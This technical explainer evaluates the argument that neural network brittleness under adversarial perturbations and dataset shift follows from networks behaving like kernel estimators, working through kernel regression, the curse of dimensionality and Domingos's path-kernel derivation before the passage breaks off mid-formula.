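# Why neural networks fail under small input changes: the kernel-estimator explanation and its limits

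## What brittleness is, and the kernel explanation of it

Brittleness is the tendency of a model that does well on ordinary test data to fail when its inputs change in ways that would hardly affect a person's performance. Neural networks fail this way mainly when an attacker searches for a slight change to an input that makes the network err, or when the data start to come from a new source, such as a hospital with a different slide scanner. Researchers do not agree on the cause. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that trained networks are approximately kernel machines, an older kind of model that predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples. Statisticians expect such models to do badly away from their examples when each input consists of many numbers, and Domingos suggested that networks are brittle for the same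 reason.

Most of the evidence concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. The inputs here are mostly images, stored as lists of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it corresponds to a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Training points are the examples used to fit the network. A query point is a new input whose label the network has to predict, and ordinary accuracy is the share of held-out query points that it labels correctly.

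### Small changes chosen by an attacker

Researchers have studied this failure since December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change, measured by vector length, that would produce a wrong label of their choosing while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. They found a change that worked for every image they tried, in every network they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the day, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though a person could barely tell them from the originals. Some altered images also misled networks with other designs, or networks that had no training images in common with the first. Among six digit classifiers, the share that carried over ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

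*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example as an input with a small but "intentionally worst-case" change that makes the model answer wrongly with high confidence. It attributes these errors to the largely linear behaviour of networks. One of the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested labelled all its training images correctly. Deliberately chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero, but random noise nearly twice as large caused no errors.

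There are two common ways to measure the size of a change to an image. If δ_j is the change to the j-th number in the image, the L2 norm, √(Σ δ_j²), is the straight-line distance between the original and the changed image, and the L∞ norm, max |δ_j|, is the largest change to any single number. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ norm of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255 before rescaling, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. For comparison, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, put the expected squared distance between two images of random noise at 512, which makes them roughly 22.6 apart.

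Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly, both unaltered and after every change within the limit. Nobody can check every change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the network still labels correctly. A stronger attack may later lower this figure, which is why Salvatore and colleagues call it an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The usual tool is AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attack-resistant networks, describes it as an ensemble of white-box attacks, which use the network's internals, and black-box attacks, which do not.

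The standard example is WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer image network at the bottom of the RobustBench leaderboard. After conventional training, it reaches 94.78% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench lists its robust accuracy at 8/255 as 0%. For essentially every photograph the network classifies correctly, some change of at most eight steps per colour value makes it classify the photograph incorrectly.

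Defences have closed much of this gap. The most widely studied is adversarial training, which also fits the network to adversarial examples generated during training. A network trained this way reached 44.04% robust accuracy in 2018. The best entry on RobustBench now, which Bartoldson and co-workers presented in 2024, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. It is a much larger network, and its training used an extra 300 million synthetic images. Attacks still change its answer from right to wrong on about one test photograph in five.

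*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the Bartoldson network first. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, checked all 98 robust models on this track in July and found none from later than 2024. The field may have slowed down, or people may have stopped submitting. A vision transformer, a different kind of network, has reached 74.97% outside the leaderboard. Bunzel names another winner, MeanSparse, which scores 75.28% against AutoAttack. But the leaderboard ranks by the lowest figure anyone has obtained, and a further attack cut MeanSparse's score to 73.10%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that the leaderboard also generally excludes defences that add randomness to their predictions, because these often make attacks harder to compute without making the network much more robust.

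Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. On this track, Bunzel reports that their accuracy is on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

### Data from a new source

A distribution shift occurs when the queries come from a different process than the training data. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which such shifts arise naturally. They treat each dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries, whose proportions differ between the training data and the queries. In the extreme case, the queries come from a domain absent from the training data.

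Their tumour data are an extreme case of this sort. The network must decide whether small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals contain tumour. The hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan the tissue. Networks trained on patches from three of the hospitals correctly labelled 93.2% of fresh patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital not used in training. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated the training in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* and got 96.6% on the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on two others.

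A gap like this can overstate the effect of changing hospitals, because the new hospital's slides may be harder to read, and a network trained there would also make more errors on them. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test data fixed and vary only the training data. That requires many labelled examples from the new source, and their tumour figures come from the simpler comparison.

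A shift also does not guarantee a failure. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran an existing pathology model, PathGen-CLIP, on images from the same five hospitals without further training. By four statistical measures, the images from the fourth and fifth hospitals both differed greatly from those of the other three. At the fourth, the model's AUC, a score for how well it ranks tumour patches above normal ones, fell by about 0.25. At the fifth it rose slightly, although by one of the measures that hospital's images differed about twice as much as the fourth's. The network that Vadlamani and colleagues trained did worst at the fifth hospital, where PathGen-CLIP did well. The comparison is rough because one team measured accuracy and the other AUC, but it suggests that the size of a shift does not determine how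 well a given model will perform.

Resisting attacks is also different from coping with shifts. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a conventionally trained WideResNet correctly labels 74.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs under heavy artificial fog, while three attack-resistant networks correctly label between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average across many kinds of image corruption.

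### The argument from kernels

A kernel is a function that returns a score for how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of the scores between the query and each training point, plus a constant. A kernel estimator predicts by combining the training labels, with weights set by such scores.

Brittleness is a minor topic in Domingos's paper, covered in one sentence of the discussion section. The paper's theorem describes what gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that fits nearly all networks, produces in the end, and the discussion focuses on how to interpret networks and whether they really discover new representations of the data. In the sentence on brittleness, Domingos writes that the performance of deep models can "degrade rapidly as the query point moves away from the nearest training instance", and that this is "what is expected of kernel estimators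 in high-dimensional spaces". He cites the 2013 work of Szegedy and colleagues for the degradation, and *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, a 2004 textbook by Härdle, Müller and Werwatz, for the expectation. He gives no experiment or derivation on the point, and claims only that the theorem "sheds light on" brittleness.

Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. Networks trained by gradient descent are approximately kernel machines.
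2. In high-dimensional spaces, kernel estimators get worse quickly as the query moves away from the training points.
3. So trained networks get worse quickly as the query moves away from their training points.

The proof of step 1 assumes that the learning rate (the setting that scales each training step) is small enough for the network's parameters to trace a smooth curve. Domingos considers this a good approximation in practice but leaves open how far the result extends beyond it. The resulting kernel machine uses the path kernel, which compares how the network's outputs at two inputs respond to small changes in the parameters and sums this comparison over training. Its weights and constant depend on the query, whereas in a textbook kernel machine they stay the same for every query. The argument works only if this dependence is mild enough for facts about ordinary kernel machines to still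 apply.

Step 2 is a statistical claim, and whether it holds depends on the kernel and on what counts as the dimension. The kernel is usually assumed to be local, meaning its score falls towards zero as two inputs move apart, so training points have little influence on distant queries. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, but Salvatore and colleagues estimate, using a method that can underestimate the number, that natural images of any one class vary in only about 20 independent directions. A penalty that grows with dimension would be far smaller at 20 than at 3,072, so anyone using step 2 has to say which number governs the kernel estimate.

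The conclusion then follows only if both premises concern the same kind of kernel. Step 2 needs the distance between inputs to control their similarity. The path kernel need not work like that, and Domingos presents this as an advantage in the same discussion section. He writes that path kernels "combat the curse of dimensionality", which is the exponential growth in the data needed for a given accuracy as the number of dimensions increases. They do so because two inputs that are far apart can still count as similar if the model's derivatives at both are similar. His example is a sine wave, whose peaks are all similar in this sense however far apart they are. This advantage is compatible with the kernel explanation of brittleness only if the path kernels of real networks still fall off quickly along the directions in which those networks fail.

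The conclusion must also fit the observed failures. An adversarial change within 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74, so the distance to its nearest training point can grow by no more than that. In the digit experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, the images were already training points, and larger random changes did not change the labels the network gave them. To explain these errors, a kernel account needs similarity scores that change sharply over short distances, and much more sharply in some directions than in others. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods does not hold for deep networks. To explain the tumour case, the patches from unfamiliar hospitals would have to be dissimilar to the training patches under the path kernel, and the network's errors would have to increase with that dissimilarity.

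## How kernel estimators predict, and why high dimension makes them worse

The second step of Domingos's argument is about kernel estimators in general and doesn't involve neural networks. It claims that these estimators become less accurate as a query moves away from the training points, and that having many dimensions makes this worse. Three training points on a line are enough to study the effect of distance alone.

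### Two estimators and three training points

The Nadaraya-Watson estimator predicts a weighted average of the training labels:

f(x) = Σ_i K(x, x_i) y_i / Σ_i K(x, x_i)

Here x is the query, x_i is the i-th training point, y_i is its label and K is the kernel. The division makes the weights add up to 1, so if the kernel is never negative, the prediction stays between the smallest and largest training labels.

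Kernel ridge regression first fits a function to the labels. In the set-up of Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, the fitted function is the f that minimises

Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²

The sum penalises errors on the training labels. The norm ‖f‖ comes with the kernel and measures how complicated f is by that kernel's standard, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. The solution has a closed form:

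f(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y

In the formula for α, K is the matrix of scores between all pairs of training points, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of labels. If K has an inverse, the function's predictions at the training points approach their exact labels as λ shrinks to zero.

The usual example of a local kernel is the Gaussian, K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²). The bandwidth σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The kernel's value is 0.37 for inputs one bandwidth apart and 0.0001 for inputs three bandwidths apart.

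In this example, the training points are 0, 1 and 2, their labels are 1, 3 and 2, σ = 1, and λ goes to zero. The table gives the predictions at four queries. Its last two columns use kernels without a bandwidth, which come up below.

| Query | Nadaraya-Watson, Gaussian | Ridge, Gaussian | Ridge, linear | Ridge, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.40 | 2.84 | 2.10 | 2.88 |
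| 3 | 2.05 | 0.43 | 4.20 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.0001 | 7.00 | −19.00 |

At 1.5, the scores with the three training points are 0.11, 0.78 and 0.78. Nadaraya-Watson turns them into weights of 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47 on the labels and predicts 2.40. Ridge regression also predicts a weighted sum of the labels, but with weights of −0.13, 0.63 and 0.55. Because ridge weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, a ridge prediction can fall outside the range of the labels. At the training point 1, ridge regression predicts that point's label, 3, while Nadaraya-Watson also averages in the neighbours' labels and predicts 2.36.

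The two methods' predictions diverge at 5, three bandwidths beyond the last training point. The largest score there is only 0.0001. Nadaraya-Watson divides by the sum of the scores, and the nearest point contributes more than 99.9% of that sum, so the prediction is almost exactly that point's label. Ridge regression does not divide by the sum, so its prediction is close to zero.

*The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) describes how, if a kernel machine's scores level off with distance, its output tends to a constant far from all the data. With a Gaussian kernel, this is the constant b that many kernel machines add to the sum. If b is not zero, a classifier that uses only the sign of the output gives every distant query the same class. If b is zero, the sign still depends on the nearest training point, except where two training points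 are almost equally close. So the ridge output of 0.0001 at query 5, though nearly zero, still assigns a definite class.

Whether a query is far from the training points depends on the bandwidth. With σ = 0.2, the query 1.5 lies two and a half bandwidths from both its neighbours. The ridge prediction there drops to 0.01, although the neighbours' labels are 3 and 2. Nadaraya-Watson gives 2.50, the average of the two. With σ = 10, all three training points get nearly equal scores, so Nadaraya-Watson returns about 2, the mean of all the labels, for any query among them.

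The kernel's width trades bias against variance. A wide kernel smooths away real variation in the target, the function the labels follow apart from noise, and this error is called bias. With a narrow kernel, each prediction depends on only a few labels, so their noise passes into it almost undiminished. This error is called variance. For Nadaraya-Watson, if the noise in each label has variance v, the variance of the prediction is v times the sum of the squared weights. One over that sum is the effective number of examples behind the prediction, which is about 2.3 out of 3 at the query 1.5 with σ = 1.

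### Kernels that do not fade with distance

With some kernels, predictions far from the data neither fade to a constant nor copy the nearest label. One is the linear kernel, K(x, x') = x · x', which is the dot product of the two inputs and grows as they move away from the origin in the same direction. In the example, ridge regression with this kernel gives the best straight line through the origin, 1.4x. With the quadratic kernel (1 + x · x')², it gives the one parabola that passes through all three points. At x = 5 the line is at 7 and the parabola is at −19, and both move further from zero as x increases. These predictions may be badly wrong far from the data, or exactly right if the target happens to be a line or a parabola.

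Linear models bear directly on the kernel explanation because Domingos's theorem covers them. He notes that the path kernel of a linear model reduces to the dot product of the data points. A linear model trained by gradient descent is therefore a kernel machine in his sense, but its kernel is not local, so the theorem does not imply that the model's predictions get worse as the query moves away from the training points.

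In the same example, Gaussian ridge regression failed at the query 5 even though there was only one input variable. A local kernel machine's predictions carry little information far from the data in any number of dimensions, but high dimension makes a query more likely to be far away.

### What dimension does to local averages

Suppose the data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions. A smaller cube that holds a fraction p of the data has sides of length p^(1/d). A cube that holds 1% of the data has sides of length 0.01 in one dimension, 0.63 in 10 dimensions, 0.955 in 100, and 0.9985 in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. So in 100 dimensions, an estimator that averages over the nearest 1% of the data averages over almost the full range of every input variable.

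Distances also become nearly equal in high dimension. Two images of random noise are 22.6 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. Among 50,000 such images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the nearest to a new noise image would be only about 4% closer than average, so its label would be little more informative than the others. This is an extreme case, because real photographs are far from evenly spread.

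The trade-off between bias and variance turns this geometry into a rate. For a wide class of kernel estimators, Bengio and colleagues give the expected squared error, apart from label noise, as

error = C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴

where n is the number of training points and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is variance and the second is squared bias. Halving the bandwidth divides the bias term by 16. In 10 dimensions it also multiplies the variance term by 1,024, because the neighbourhood around each query now holds about a thousandth of the data it held before. The best compromise is a bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and the error then shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)).

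A cleverer method does not get around this without further assumptions. The minimax rate is the speed at which the error falls for the best possible method on the hardest target in a given class. For squared error it is

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

where s is the smoothness of the target, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. For s = 1 the slope is bounded but may change abruptly. The kernel formula above is the case s = 2. According to *Learning with High-Dimensional Data*, various learning algorithms reach the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor.

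To halve the error, n has to grow by a factor of 2^(1+d/(2s)). With s = 1, that means 64 times the data at d = 10 and 2^51 times, or about two million billion, at d = 100. Density estimation, which means estimating how thickly data lie in each region, behaves in the same way. For s = 2, the teaching notes *The curse of dimensionality* calculate that matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension takes 251 points in two dimensions and 63,096 in eight.

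Smoothness offsets dimension in these formulas, because the factor depends only on the ratio d/s. A target in 100 dimensions with s = 50 needs four times the data to halve the error. *Learning with High-Dimensional Data* also cautions against the common habit of inferring the curse directly from the exponent, partly because the rate is asymptotic and leaves out constants, which may matter more than the exponent at any realistic n. A minimax rate also describes the hardest target in the class, and the labelling of photographs may be a much easier one.

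### What the cited textbook supports

Domingos's only source for the second step is the textbook by Härdle, Müller and Werwatz. In its chapter *Semiparametric and Generalized Regression Models*, Härdle, Werwatz and colleagues (2004) call the curse of dimensionality "one of the major problems" of nonparametric regression with several inputs, and add that fully general models of this kind are often too flexible for detailed inference. The error formula with C₁ and C₂ also comes from the textbook, by way of Bengio and colleagues.

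Both statements describe an estimator's overall accuracy for a given amount of data. The formula gives the error averaged over queries and does not include the distance from a query to its nearest training point. The textbook is therefore good support for the claim that kernel estimators are inaccurate in high dimensions, but weaker support for the claim that they are accurate near their training points and quickly fail further out.

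Bengio and colleagues come closer to supporting Domingos's explanation. They argue that in high dimensions, neither the constant nor the nearest training point gives a good prediction for a distant query, because the constant ignores the query and the nearest point is hardly nearer than the rest. They call this argument mathematically trivial but powerful. However, they also note that when the bandwidth is smaller than the scale of the data, a random test point is quite likely to be far from its nearest neighbour. The failure they describe would then be common on ordinary test data, which is a problem for the kernel explanation.

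### Targets that vary many times

Bengio and colleagues argue that difficulty depends on the target's "apparent complexity", meaning how many times it varies across the space. The number of dimensions is only an indirect measure of that difficulty. A local kernel machine needs training examples of each variation, even when a short rule describes all of them.

Their main theorem on this point is that, along any straight line, the output of a Gaussian kernel machine with k terms of equal bandwidth crosses zero at most 2k times. Each term is centered on a training point, so a classifier that must change its answer 2k times along some line needs at least k training points. They draw a wavy class boundary that a straight line crosses 19 times. A Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 10 terms to reproduce it, and more for each additional wave, whereas a learner that could represent a sine wave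 would need only a few parameters.

*The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, a conference paper by Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux from the same year, uses the parity function to show the effect of dimension. The input is a string of d bits, and the label is +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd, so changing any single bit changes the label. The paper proves that a Gaussian kernel machine with terms centered on possible inputs needs at least 2^(d−1) terms, half the number of possible strings, to label every string correctly. For 15 bits that is 16,384 terms, and each additional bit doubles the number.

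The technical report includes an experiment on the parity of 15-bit strings. The authors trained a support vector machine, a common kind of kernel classifier, on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings, using a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.5. It labelled the training strings correctly but got 90% of 20,000 other strings wrong, far worse than guessing. The bandwidth was so narrow that the machine behaved much like a nearest-neighbour rule, and most test strings were one bit away from a training string, the smallest possible distance. Most of the errors were on these strings, because a local kernel works only if nearby inputs tend to have similar labels, and changing one bit always reverses the parity label.

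The sign-change theorem is about reproducing a boundary exactly, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a much simpler boundary may be good enough if few data points lie near the true one. In their wavy example, two Gaussians can produce a straight line that might be enough. Parity is also an artificial target, though they note that it extends to a smooth function of the sum of the inputs. Nobody knows how many variations the boundary between cats and dogs has in pixel space, so the theorem gives no figure for CIFAR-10.

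Much of the difficulty also comes from having to center the kernel terms on training points. If they can be centered anywhere, d + 1 Gaussians along the diagonal of the cube are enough to solve parity. Bengio and colleagues conclude that learners that do not rely on smoothness alone could learn such targets from few examples. For instance, a learner biased toward functions with short computer programs would easily learn both parity and the sine wave. Domingos cites their paper when he writes that path kernels help with highly variable functions.

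### Kernels that treat every direction alike

Donhauser and colleagues find a different limit, which does not depend on the kernel being narrow. They study rotation-invariant kernels, whose scores depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their dot product. Rotating both inputs together does not change the score, so the kernel cannot favour any input or group of inputs over another. The Gaussian kernel is rotation-invariant. So is the tangent kernel of very wide, fully connected networks, which matters for the first step of Domingos's argument.

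Their theorem lets the dimension grow with the number of training examples, n. The dimension here is the effective dimension, which is the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance in the direction where they vary most. If the effective dimension grows like n^β for some β above zero, kernel ridge regression can at best learn a polynomial of limited degree. The limit is ⌊2/β⌋ when the inputs lie on a sphere and 2⌊2/β⌋ otherwise, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, if the effective dimension grows like the square root of n, the limits are 4 and 8. Any part of the target that no polynomial of that degree can match remains in the error however large n becomes, even if the labels contain no noise.

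In high dimensions, two independent inputs are almost at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero relative to their lengths. The dot products in the kernel formula therefore fall in a narrow range around zero, except when both inputs are the same point. Over that range, the first few terms of a power series approximate the kernel almost perfectly. Since the prediction is a weighted sum of kernel scores, it is close to a low-degree polynomial in the query.

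Donhauser and colleagues fitted 100 noiseless samples of sin(2πx₁), which depends only on the first input. As they added inputs that had no effect on the labels, the fitted curve flattened from a wave into a straight line. With a cubic target, the error of the Laplace kernel, which has a sharper peak than the Gaussian, rose in steps as the dimension grew relative to the amount of data, until the kernel did no better than the best linear function.

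Changing the bandwidth does not seem to help. If it is too small relative to the effective dimension, the prediction goes to zero almost everywhere, as it did halfway between training points in the example with σ = 0.2. The authors prove that for very large bandwidths, the same limit on the degree holds for some kernels, including the Laplace kernel. They conjecture that no bandwidth in between removes the limit.

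Earlier work by Liang and colleagues proved that kernel regression succeeds in high dimensions, assuming that the norm ‖f‖ of the target stays bounded as the dimension grows. Donhauser and colleagues show that for several common kernels this assumption fails even for very simple targets, such as one that returns the first input coordinate. The assumption looks harmless when the dimension is fixed but becomes strong as the dimension grows.

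Applying the theorem to real images takes some care. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, a naive calculation gives β = 0.74 and a polynomial of degree 2 or 4, which would be a very poor description of what a cat looks like. But the theorem concerns a limit in which n and the dimension both go to infinity, and a single dataset does not determine how the two grow together. Photographs also vary much more in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others, so their effective dimension is much lower than 3,072. The theorem also assumes that inputs are linear mixtures of independent random numbers, possibly rescaled to a sphere. Finally, its degree limits are not tight, according to the paper, since a related analysis in a more special setting gives ⌊1/β⌋.

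### What escapes the curse

Data can have many coordinates and still vary in only a few independent ways. Bengio and colleagues explain that if the training points lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface inside the larger space, a local method depends on the dimension of that surface. The method uses only distances between a query and its near neighbours, and over short stretches the straight-line distance is almost the same as the distance along the surface. The intrinsic dimension then replaces d in the rate.

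With s = 1 and the rough estimate of 20 dimensions for natural images of one class, halving the error takes 2^11, or 2,048, times as much data, compared with 2^1537 times as much if all 3,072 dimensions are used. With s = 2 and 20 dimensions, the factor falls to 64. This is within reach for some datasets, though each further halving requires another factor of 64.

Intrinsic dimension differs from the effective dimension used by Donhauser and colleagues. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but may spread its variance almost evenly over all 100 directions. Their theorem does not cover such data, so a kernel may do much better on it than the effective dimension alone suggests.

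Kernel estimators can also need less data when the target is a sum of many terms that each depend on only a few inputs, such as the pixels of a small patch. A kernel with the same structure, which compares two images patch by patch, can then learn at a rate set by the size of one patch. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 values, so with s = 1, halving the error takes about 23,000 times the data, far less than 2^1537 times. Patches of real images also have a low intrinsic dimension, so the amount of data needed could be much smaller.

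Donhauser and colleagues point to kernels that are not rotation-invariant as a way past their limit. Convolutional kernels, which work on image patches, are one example and can perform quite well on CIFAR-10. Selecting inputs is a cruder way to break the symmetry. Using data on 372 house sales with 107 features each, the researchers added features one at a time, starting with the most useful. The error first fell and then rose. Exact fits and ridge fits had nearly the same error, which suggests that the error rose because the extra features made the kernel worse at capturing the target, not because of noise.

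A restriction on the target can also remove the dimension from the exponent. *Kolmogorov GAM Networks are all you need!* (Polson and Sokolov, 2024) contrasts two classical results on approximating a function with M simple terms. For general functions of smoothness r, the error shrinks like M^(−r/d), so with r = 1 and d = 10, halving it takes 1,024 times as many terms. If a condition on the Fourier transform limits the function's rapid oscillations, the error shrinks like M^(−1/2) in any dimension, and halving it takes only four times as many terms. Both results concern how many terms an approximation needs, and a learner still has to find the right ones from data. Sums of Gaussians can also reach the faster rate, but as with parity, this relies on being free to choose where the Gaussians are centered.

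### Ordinary test points are already far away

A good theory of brittleness has to explain both accuracy and failure. The conventionally trained WideResNet classifies 94.78% of ordinary photographs correctly but has almost no robust accuracy. An estimator suffering from the curse of dimensionality would not have reached that 94.78%, because in high dimensions even ordinary test points lie far from the training data, and it would make large errors on them too.

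If the network is a kernel estimator, a low intrinsic dimension or a well-chosen kernel could let it escape the curse of dimensionality. That would explain its accuracy, but high dimension would then no longer explain its failure under attack. If the estimator is accurate despite the distance between a test photograph and its nearest training photograph, dimension alone gives no reason for it to fail when an attack adds at most 1.74 to that distance.

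A more promising reply is that the attack moves the image off the surface on which natural images lie, into a region without any data. For the Gaussian kernel one can work out what this does. An attack that adds the vector δ to a query multiplies the ratio between the scores of two training points x_i and x_j by

exp(2 δ · (x_i − x_j)/σ²)

If the surface is flat and δ is perpendicular to it, δ is also perpendicular to every difference x_i − x_j, so neither the ratio nor the Nadaraya-Watson prediction changes. The ridge prediction shrinks by the factor exp(−‖δ‖²/σ²) but keeps its sign, so the predicted class stays the same if there is no added constant. On a curved surface this holds only approximately, but leaving the surface is still not enough to make a Gaussian kernel classifier misclassify an input.

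An attack along the line between two training points changes the ratio of their scores by an amount that depends on the bandwidth. For two noise images 22.6 apart, the largest attack has a length of 1.74. If the bandwidth is also 22.6, this attack can change the ratio by at most 17%, which would matter only for queries that were nearly tied. If the bandwidth is 5, it can change the ratio by a factor of about 23. A narrow bandwidth can therefore make a kernel estimator fragile, but it also makes the estimator behave more like the nearest-neighbour rule, where the curse of dimensionality reduces ordinary accuracy most.

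Ridge regression can also fail in a way that Nadaraya-Watson can't, because its coefficients can be large and of opposite signs. Large contributions can then almost cancel at a test point but stop cancelling a short distance away in some direction. Such a kernel machine could be accurate on test data but fragile. The convergence rates allow such coefficients but don't require them.

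## In what sense a trained network is a kernel machine

A kernel machine's behavior depends on its kernel, so calling a trained network a kernel machine explains little until we know the kernel. Domingos derives a formula for it using little more than the chain rule.

### From gradient descent to a kernel

Let f_w(x) be the output of a network with parameters w at the input x, for simplicity a single number. Training lowers a loss L, the sum over the training points of an error ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i). Gradient descent does this by repeatedly taking a small step against the gradient of L. As the learning rate goes to zero, the steps merge into a smooth path w(t), known as gradient flow:

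dw/dt = −∇_w L

By the chain rule, the output at a query x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = ∇_w f(x) · dw/dt = −∇_w f(x) · ∇_w L

The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs at the training points. Applying the chain rule again gives ∇_w L = Σ_i ℓ'_i ∇_w f(x_i), where ℓ'_i is the derivative of the error with respect to the output at x_i. For the squared error ½(f − y)², this is the output minus the label. Substituting it gives

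df(x)/dt = −Σ_i ℓ'_i K_t(x, x_i), with K_t(x, x') = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x')

The tangent kernel at time t, K_t, gives two inputs a high score if the same small change to the parameters would move both outputs in the same direction. If the output at x_i is too low and the score between x_i and x is positive, correcting the error at x_i also raises the output at x.

Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives

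f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σ_i ∫ ℓ'_i K_t(x, x_i) dt

Finally, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel K(x, x_i) = ∫ K_t(x, x_i) dt, and obtains

f_T(x) = Σ_i a_i(x) K(x, x_i) + b(x)

The constant b(x) is the output of the untrained network. The coefficient a_i(x) is the average of −ℓ'_i over training, weighted by the tangent kernel between x and x_i. The tangent kernel can be negative, so a_i(x) is not always an average in the usual sense, and it is undefined if the path kernel is zero.

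### A linear model, worked through

For the linear model f_w(x) = w · x, the gradient with respect to w is x. The tangent kernel is therefore x · x' throughout training, and the path kernel is T(x · x').

In the earlier example, the training points are 0, 1 and 2 and their labels are 1, 3 and 2. Gradient flow on the squared error, starting from slope w = 0, follows dw/dt = 7 − 5w, so w(t) = 1.4(1 − e^(−5t)). The slope approaches 1.4, the same slope that ridge regression gave with the linear kernel.

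The theorem's sum also gives this line. After T = 10, the training point at 1 contributes 16.28x to the prediction and the point at 2 contributes −14.88x, for a total of 1.40x. The point at 0 contributes nothing because its dot product with every query is zero. Doubling the training time barely changes the prediction but roughly doubles both contributions, because no line through the origin fits both labels and the remaining errors keep adding to each contribution. Domingos suggests that the theorem makes networks easier to interpret by expressing them as sums over training examples, but here the size of each term depends mostly on when training stopped.

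Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) also show in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the formula is exact for linear regression, even with training steps of ordinary size. The tangent kernel never changes in this case, so the weighted average becomes a plain one. The coefficients are therefore the same for every query, which makes a linear model a kernel machine in the textbook sense.

### Coefficients that depend on the query

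In most networks the tangent kernel changes during training. One query may be similar to a training point mainly early in training and another mainly late, so the training point gets different coefficients for the two queries. Domingos acknowledges this in his first remark on the theorem, but argues that the coefficients still play much the same role as in ordinary kernel machines, because examples that the loss was more sensitive to during training get more weight.

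But if the coefficients may vary freely with the query, every function has this form. For any training point whose score K(x, x_i) is not zero, setting its coefficient to (f(x) − b(x))/K(x, x_i) and all the others to zero gives f(x). The theorem's content is therefore its specific formula for the coefficients. Results about ordinary kernel machines, such as the limit of 2k sign changes that Bengio and colleagues proved for Gaussian kernels, assume that the coefficients are the same for every query, so they do not automatically apply to networks.

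Courtois and colleagues find the weights' dependence on the query x hard to interpret and propose stopping the derivation one step earlier. At any moment in training, the rate of change of the output is exactly a kernel machine, with weights −ℓ'_i that do not depend on x. The trained network is then the untrained one plus a long series of small kernel machines, each with its own kernel.

Domingos's second remark suggests another solution, moving ℓ'_i inside the integral and treating it as part of the kernel, which makes every coefficient −1. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object to a similar construction that Chen and co-workers proposed in 2021. The loss derivative depends on only one of the two inputs, so swapping them changes the value. Kernels must be symmetric, so the result is not a kernel and theorems about kernels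 do not apply to it.

The constant b(x) also varies with the query, since an untrained network gives different outputs for different inputs. If the loss includes a penalty on large parameters, b(x) has another term that accumulates throughout training.

### Finite steps and practical optimisers

Real training takes steps of finite size. Courtois and colleagues extend the formula to this case with an error of order Σ η_k², where η_k is the size of the k-th step. One of their small experiments uses 10,000 steps of size 0.01, which makes this sum equal to 1, so the bound alone does not show that the error was small.

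Bell and colleagues remove the error. During one step, the parameters move in a straight line from w_s to w_{s+1}, in a direction set by the training gradients at the start of the step. The query's gradient, on the other hand, changes along the way. So they hold the training gradients fixed and average the query's gradient over the line:

f_{s+1}(x) − f_s(x) = −ε Σ_i ℓ'_i ∫₀¹ ∇_w f_{w_s(t)}(x) · ∇_w f_{w_s}(x_i) dt

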